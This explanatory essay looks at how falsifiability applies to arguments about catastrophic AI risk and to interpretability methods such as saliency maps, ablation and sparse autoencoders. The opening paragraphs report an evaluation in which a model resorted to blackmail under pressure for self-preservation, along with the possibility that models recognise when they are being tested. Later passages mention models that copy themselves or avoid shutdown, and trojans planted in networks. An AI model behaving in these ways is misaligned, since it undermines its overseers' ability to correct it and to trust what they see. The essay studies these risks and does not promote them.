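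Later evidence partly supports them. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the blackmail came mainly from training on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. On that account, the model was imitating what people had written, and training it on different text should reduce the behaviour. But a model that copies fictional villains need not have human motives, so this is a further explanation. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), also said the exercise was meant to have "results that are visceral enough to land with people". A striking result from a scenario built to produce one may be consistent with several explanations.

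Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers repeatedly train them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that such reasoning would justify any suspicion. A colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The comparison is only partly fair, because people know from long experience that colleagues rarely poison each other, whereas nobody has any record of how superintelligent machines behave.

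Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently hold that friendliness in ordinary conversation is weak evidence and behaviour under pressure is strong evidence, but then good behaviour under pressure has to count too. With the figures above, if a model hadn't blackmailed anyone, that result would have favoured easy niceness over alien drives by 90 to 40, or 2.25 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the model had recognised the test, but that would be an ad hoc rescue unless they said how someone could check, for instance by seeing whether the model behaves differently when it has no reason to suspect a test.

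Their critics have a consistency problem too. Barnett and colleagues write that the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. The lack of such cases counts against the theory only if the theory predicts them, and in that case it is falsifiable. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether the theory was always too vague to fail or its defenders reinterpreted it after it failed, which are different faults. A commenter under MIRI's announcement gave some support to the second explanation, recalling that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI and had dismissed the neural networks that developers now use.

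The dispute over the word "alien" matters less to the risk of catastrophe than either side suggests. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to Barnett and colleagues that people's preferences differ too, and that one selfish superintelligent human might well cause a disaster. Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing human intelligence, and argue that the two should therefore accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. But an AI could fit that description by resembling either a generous person or a tyrant.

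### What follows if nobody can test it yet

Vojtěch Kovařík, an AI researcher, used a thought experiment to argue that the catastrophe theory could be true even if, as critics say, no available observation separates it from its rivals. In it, people have spent their whole lives in an underground bunker and know nothing of the outside world. They see that things fall down. Newton's theory that all masses attract one another would seem stranger and more complicated to them than the idea that things fall down, and nothing in the bunker seems to attract anything else. They would have no realistic way to test Newton's theory, but it would still be correct.

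A reader objected that the bunker's inhabitants could repeat Henry Cavendish's experiment of the 1790s, which detected the gravitational pull between lead balls in a closed room. Kovařík conceded that this partly undermined his case. The objection is also a reason for critics and believers alike to look harder for a test before declaring a theory untestable, since they may have overlooked one. Kovařík thought suspicion of untestable claims often made sense as a defence against conspiracy theories and wishful thinking, but that many scientists took it too far.

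A theory can also be refuted by argument. Another reader of the Mechanize essay complained that it is silly to answer a logical argument about future systems by citing a lack of empirical evidence. But Barnett and colleagues also dispute a premise of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution produced unforeseeable human tastes, such as a love of ice cream, and that training will do the same in AI. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They therefore see training as closer to a child's upbringing, whose effects on values are often predictable. This is a serious criticism whether or not anyone can test the conclusion that AI will cause a catastrophe.

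Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose views resemble MIRI's but are milder, raised a different objection after discussing the matter with Barnett. He argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will be safe" predict the same events until it is too late, neither is more testable than the other, so critics cannot hold the lack of a test against only one of them. In his view, they should instead say that they find catastrophe less probable to begin with. Barnett had already exempted Kokotajlo from the charge because Kokotajlo had made many detailed predictions.

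Martin Randall, another commenter, replied that falsifiability isn't symmetric. Jesus returning tomorrow would refute "Jesus will not come again", but his failure to return by any given day would not refute "Jesus will come again". Randall is right in Popper's sense of the word. An undated prophecy of AI catastrophe is a bare existence claim, so no amount of waiting can refute it.

Kokotajlo answered that anyone who really believes in the return must give it some probability of happening tomorrow, so each day without it counts slightly against the belief. The same applies to AI. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in 2025 somebody gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years, with each year equally likely, and a 50 per cent chance that it never will. If humanity is still here after five years, half of the probability assigned to extinction has been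 ruled out, and the chance of extinction should fall to one third. A forecaster who keeps moving the ten-year period forward avoids lowering the estimate, and critics can fairly complain about that.

Randall illustrated the asymmetry with a suggestion he found in MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, that an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Without a deadline, the suggestion could be confirmed but never refuted, because a better AI might always succeed later. Such a success supports MIRI's view that machine intelligence can be very powerful, on which its case for catastrophe depends. It does little to support the further claim that such machines will kill everyone, since people who expect AI to be safe can expect the same success.

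Kokotajlo found this pattern frustrating. By his account, MIRI said that human-level AI was coming and would kill everyone, and most people denied both claims. As evidence for the first claim accumulated, they accepted it and called the second unfalsifiable. MIRI deserves some credit relative to people who doubted that powerful AI was coming, but being right about that does not count against the optimists who agreed.

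Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who is critical of MIRI, argued from Bayes' rule. MIRI's staff had become more confident over the years. If observations had made them more confident, then by conservation of expected evidence other observations would have made them less confident, so their theory was testable all along. One commenter replied that a mathematician can learn something without observing anything. Another said that his confidence had grown from watching other people's plans for safe AI fail, and he predicted from this that the field will continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. That prediction could be tested before any catastrophe, although people would have to agree on what counts as a clear theory.

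Kokotajlo thought that talk of falsifiability was most useful for judging people, because fortune-tellers and pundits carefully avoid predicting anything that others don't. He considered MIRI better than the average intellectual in this respect, though not the best. MIRI has little record of betting on its views. A critic quoted by MIRI's Rob Bensinger complained that an attempt to arrange a bet with Soares had failed, and that the researcher Paul Christiano's efforts with Yudkowsky had produced little beyond a bet on when AI would solve a mathematics olympiad challenge.

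### A search for evidence that would change minds

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (March 2024), describes an attempt to find out what the two sides would accept as a test. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, recruited 22 people for the eight-week project in the spring of 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) and two experts on AI or related risks. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the eleven concerned participants, who were all domain experts.

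Participants read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, though many participants said they had changed their forecasts for reasons other than the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

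One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find models with dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves without help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. If nobody had found such capabilities by 2030, the concerned group would become less worried, so the catastrophe theory, as these eleven people held it, was open to contrary evidence. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points, or roughly 5 per cent, of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants.

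This is partly because the groups wanted different evidence. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power, while the concerned group's were about progress in alignment research. Research that settled one group's doubts would therefore often not persuade the other.

The groups also agreed on much of the long-term outlook. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery. They differed mostly about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the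 sceptics' was 2450. A test in 2030 could do little to refute either date.

The study had only 22 participants, and one group came largely from a single movement, so its results don't show how the wider public or most AI researchers would respond. It also measured what people expected would change their minds, which may differ from what actually does. A later journal article, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), presents the work as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. Most of the questions will have answers by 2030, which will show which group better predicted the near future. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should affect trust in the same group's forecast for 2100.

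## Falsifiable hypotheses in interpretability research

Forecasters must wait until 2030 for most of those answers, but researchers who study the inside of neural networks can often test a claim the same afternoon. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the previous layer. Training sets the weights, which determine how much each of those earlier activations counts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight exactly, can repeat an experiment perfectly and can intervene anywhere in the network.

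In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field made too little use of tests that could falsify its hypotheses. They opened by quoting Popper's claim that a scientific statement about reality must be falsifiable, and argued that researchers too often accepted a persuasive picture instead of a test. They thought intuition was especially risky here because networks work in so many dimensions. For example, a bell curve has most of its mass near the middle, but in many dimensions most of the mass of the equivalent distribution lies in a thin shell some distance from the centre.

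Correct outputs don't show that a claim about a network's inner workings is true, because another network could produce the same outputs in a different way. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give the example of a network that recognises rectangles. Someone might claim that some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final part checks for four right angles. A researcher could contradict this claim by switching off the supposed right-angle detectors and finding that the network still recognises rectangles as well as before. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that only match a network's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps. They make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for such steps.

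### Saliency maps and single neurons

One of Leavitt and Morcos's two cases was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. If the map for a photograph of a cat highlights the ears, that does not by itself show that the network recognises cats by their ears.

A saliency map that explains a network should change when the network changes. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained networks' weights with random ones, and many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before. The same happened when they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Many maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any information about a network. People notice edges too, so the maps looked sensible whether or not they reflected how the network worked, just as Adler's theory fitted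 every case.

Other researchers tested whether saliency maps help people predict a network's answers. People who saw the maps did no better in one study and only slightly better in another.

The other case concerned single neurons that respond selectively to one thing, such as cats' faces or the sentiment of a text. Chris Olah and colleagues, among others, had proposed such neurons as building blocks for understanding networks. If selective neurons matter most, ablating them should harm the network's performance most. But in 2018 Morcos and colleagues found that highly selective neurons were no more important than unselective ones, and perhaps less important. Another team ablated the sentiment neuron, and the network still detected sentiment almost as well.

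The evidence is more mixed than this suggests. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study of language networks as a similar result, but it found that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. Ablation also shows only what happens to a network that learned to work with a neuron in place, not whether the network needed to develop selective neurons at all. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty for selectivity. Performance largely held up, and sometimes improved.

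### Four versions of one hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a hypothesis by revising an example in stages. They begin with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function". It is unclear what it would mean for these neurons not to be the "foundation", so no result could contradict the claim.

The next version is that if selectivity is important, researchers should find selective neurons. This adds a prediction that could fail, because a network has a limited number of neurons and a search might find no selective ones. But finding some would be weak evidence, because a few might exist by chance and this version gives no baseline for comparison. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio could be close to 1.

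The third version adds an intervention. If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. "Necessary" is more precise than "important", and the experiment tests for causation instead of correlation. But removing almost any working part might lower accuracy a little, so a small drop would fit many other explanations.

The final version adds an effect size and a rival hypothesis. Ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. In an invented example, if ablating a neuron with a selectivity of 0.4 lowers accuracy by two percentage points, ablating one with a selectivity of 0.8 should lower it by about four. The rival hypothesis is that networks rely more on features spread across many neurons, each feature a weighted combination of activations. If so, removing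 the combination that represents curves should lower accuracy more than ablating single neurons. A result can now favour one hypothesis over the other, or count against both if neither intervention has the predicted effect.

Leavitt and Morcos say that this version also separates what is necessary for accuracy from what is sufficient. That claim seems overstated, because both experiments remove something, and Leavitt and Morcos had warned that ablating single neurons cannot establish sufficiency.

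Ablation experiments also need the auxiliary assumption that the rest of the network won't compensate for the ablated part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that ablation sometimes has no effect because other pathways compensate. A researcher whose prediction fails can therefore blame compensation. This is an ad hoc rescue unless they say which pathways took over, so that others can ablate those as well.

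### Random weights as a control

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now use sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. A language model then reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "words expressing kindness". Researchers score the description by how well it predicts where the feature will be active.

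In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the randomisation test to these scores. They trained autoencoders on trained Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions with random weights, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. As a further control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each word. Features from the random models often scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models, while the noise control scored close to chance.

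A high score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, though Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may still find such things. Features from random models tended to respond to one word or word fragment, while features from the later layers of trained models covered a wider range. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared features from random and trained models directly and found little similarity, less than between separate autoencoders for the same trained model. A better measure can detect a difference that the usual score misses.

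Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's activity, and in one variant they kept these directions close to random starting points. Their main comparisons, on a scale where 1 is perfect, were:

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
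|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test is causal. It might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still having Parisians speak French. The partly random autoencoder did just as well on this test. But the close results for reproducing activity and editing facts come from the mildest restriction, which let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. When the directions were completely fixed, the score for reproducing activity fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, so training does contribute something.

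Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many of them the autoencoders recovered. In their more realistic setting, all four types of autoencoder reproduced 71 per cent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike features in real networks.

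*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends routinely using random networks as controls. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to predict the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. A small number of random networks can be enough. If randomising made no difference, a trained network would outscore all 20 random networks only 1 time in 21, or just under 5 per cent of the time.

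### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

Researchers may be unsure which explanation of a trained network is right even when the network does better than every random control. Méloux and colleagues studied this in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. They trained it to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and give 1 if either holds.

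Researchers can test such explanations by copying activity from one run of the network into another. Suppose they think certain neurons represent whether both inputs are 1. The network outputs 0 when both inputs are 1. A researcher reruns it on the same inputs, but replaces those neurons' activity with their activity from a run on 0 and 1. If the explanation is right, the network should now output 1, because it still represents that at least one input is 1 but no longer that both are.

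Méloux and colleagues tried to match two algorithms to a network's neurons and found 159 mappings that passed every test of this kind, including some for each algorithm. They also searched for circuits, parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and found 85 that did so perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. In further experiments, no network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five.

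Underdetermination can let a false explanation survive testing. A researcher who proposes the wrong algorithm for a network won't detect the error if that algorithm and the real one predict the same result for every intervention the researcher tries. Searching through many candidates makes it more likely that a false explanation will pass. If, hypothetically, a wrong explanation has a 1 per cent chance of passing, someone who tries 10,000 wrong explanations can expect about 100 to pass. Passing then gives little corroboration, because the search was almost certain to find something that passed.

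A network may also contain several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, so more than one explanation may be partly right. It is then a mistake to present one of them as the only explanation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this among common cases of claims going beyond their evidence, along with assuming that a behaviour requires a mechanism because that mechanism can produce it.

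When two explanations fit the same data, researchers can test them on a case where their predictions differ. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no men in other jobs. One neuron makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article "el". If the neuron represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it represents "male", the model is only expressing gender information it already has. Sentences like those in the training data fit both interpretations, but a sentence about a man with another job could distinguish between them.

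Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they used toy networks and that large language models may behave differently. The number of explanations fell when they trained a network on several functions (up to four) at once. But when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone.

Several explanations of the same circuit can all be true if they describe it at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations depend on the chosen level, so a circuit must have more than one. This doesn't refute the finding about "exclusive or", because Méloux and colleagues kept the type of explanation fixed and looked for explanations that conflicted.

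### How current methods measure up

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues judged four families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They call a method reproducible if it finds the same mechanism again under somewhat different conditions, and predictive if it can be used to predict how a model will behave in new situations.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
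|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of interpretability methods meets all three standards. Concept bottleneck models base their answers on concepts that experts have labelled, so an expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer improves. Attention methods show which words a model weights most heavily. Researchers who use probing train a small classifier to read some property from a model's activity.

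These verdicts are judgements, and some are debatable. Probing gets a "yes" for reproducibility, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that probes also find information in randomised networks. So a method can reliably reproduce a result that doesn't show what a model has learned.

Part of the case against sparse autoencoders comes from 2024 work by Connor Kissane and colleagues. According to Lee and colleagues, activity from chat-format text had revealed a "refusal" feature, but the feature did not carry over when the same model received ordinary web text. This contradicts the claim that the feature represents refusal wherever the model is used. Someone could retreat to the narrower claim that it represents refusal in chats, which researchers could test on new chats. But that claim would be less useful to anyone using the feature to monitor a model on other kinds of text.

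Standards remain low in much of the wider field. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 3,575 genomics papers that applied interpretability methods. They found that 86 per cent used only one method and nearly half relied on whether the result looked right. When they applied five methods to the same predictions about where proteins bind to DNA, the average correlation between any two methods' rankings was below 0.4, where 1 means complete agreement.

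*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, July 2026) puts falsifiability second on a five-point checklist for explainability papers, asking whether any experiment could refute the paper's main claim. Their own survey, which also used a language model, covered 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 77 per cent proposed a new method, while 11 per cent formally defined an aim for explanations. More than half claimed to check whether their explanations matched the model. Tests are therefore common, but the random controls show that an explanation can pass a weak test too easily.

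### Usefulness and exploration

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that a falsifiable test can still be useless for engineering. He gave the example of one of his own papers, which judged ways of grouping neurons only by indirect measures. He would rather judge a tool by whether it helps people do something practical, such as finding a trojan, a hidden trigger planted to make a network misbehave. He and his colleagues tested nine tools on 12 trojans by asking people to identify each trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better tools, people chose the right answer less than half the time on average.

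Casper's objection is compatible with Popper's norm, since "this tool helps people find trojans" is a falsifiable claim. But success at such a task doesn't show that an explanation is true, because a tool might reveal the trigger while giving a mistaken account of how the network responds to it. That mistake may not matter to an engineer who only wants to remove the trojan, but it should matter to a scientist who wants to know how the network works.

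Others worry that strict standards could hold back a young science. Researchers have to notice that a neuron responds to curves before they can predict what ablating it will do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos likewise call intuition essential, provided researchers then test it.

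Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability research has no signal of progress as clear as the one in deep learning, where developers could see predictions improve on shared benchmarks. This is their reply to a bolder defence, that improvised methods could lead to sound theory, as they did in deep learning. They mainly criticise methods promoted as helping users, and are less critical of studies of model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. Researchers can therefore still publish a finding about an intriguing neuron as a conjecture, but anyone who presents the neuron as the explanation of what a network does should say which experiment would prove them wrong.
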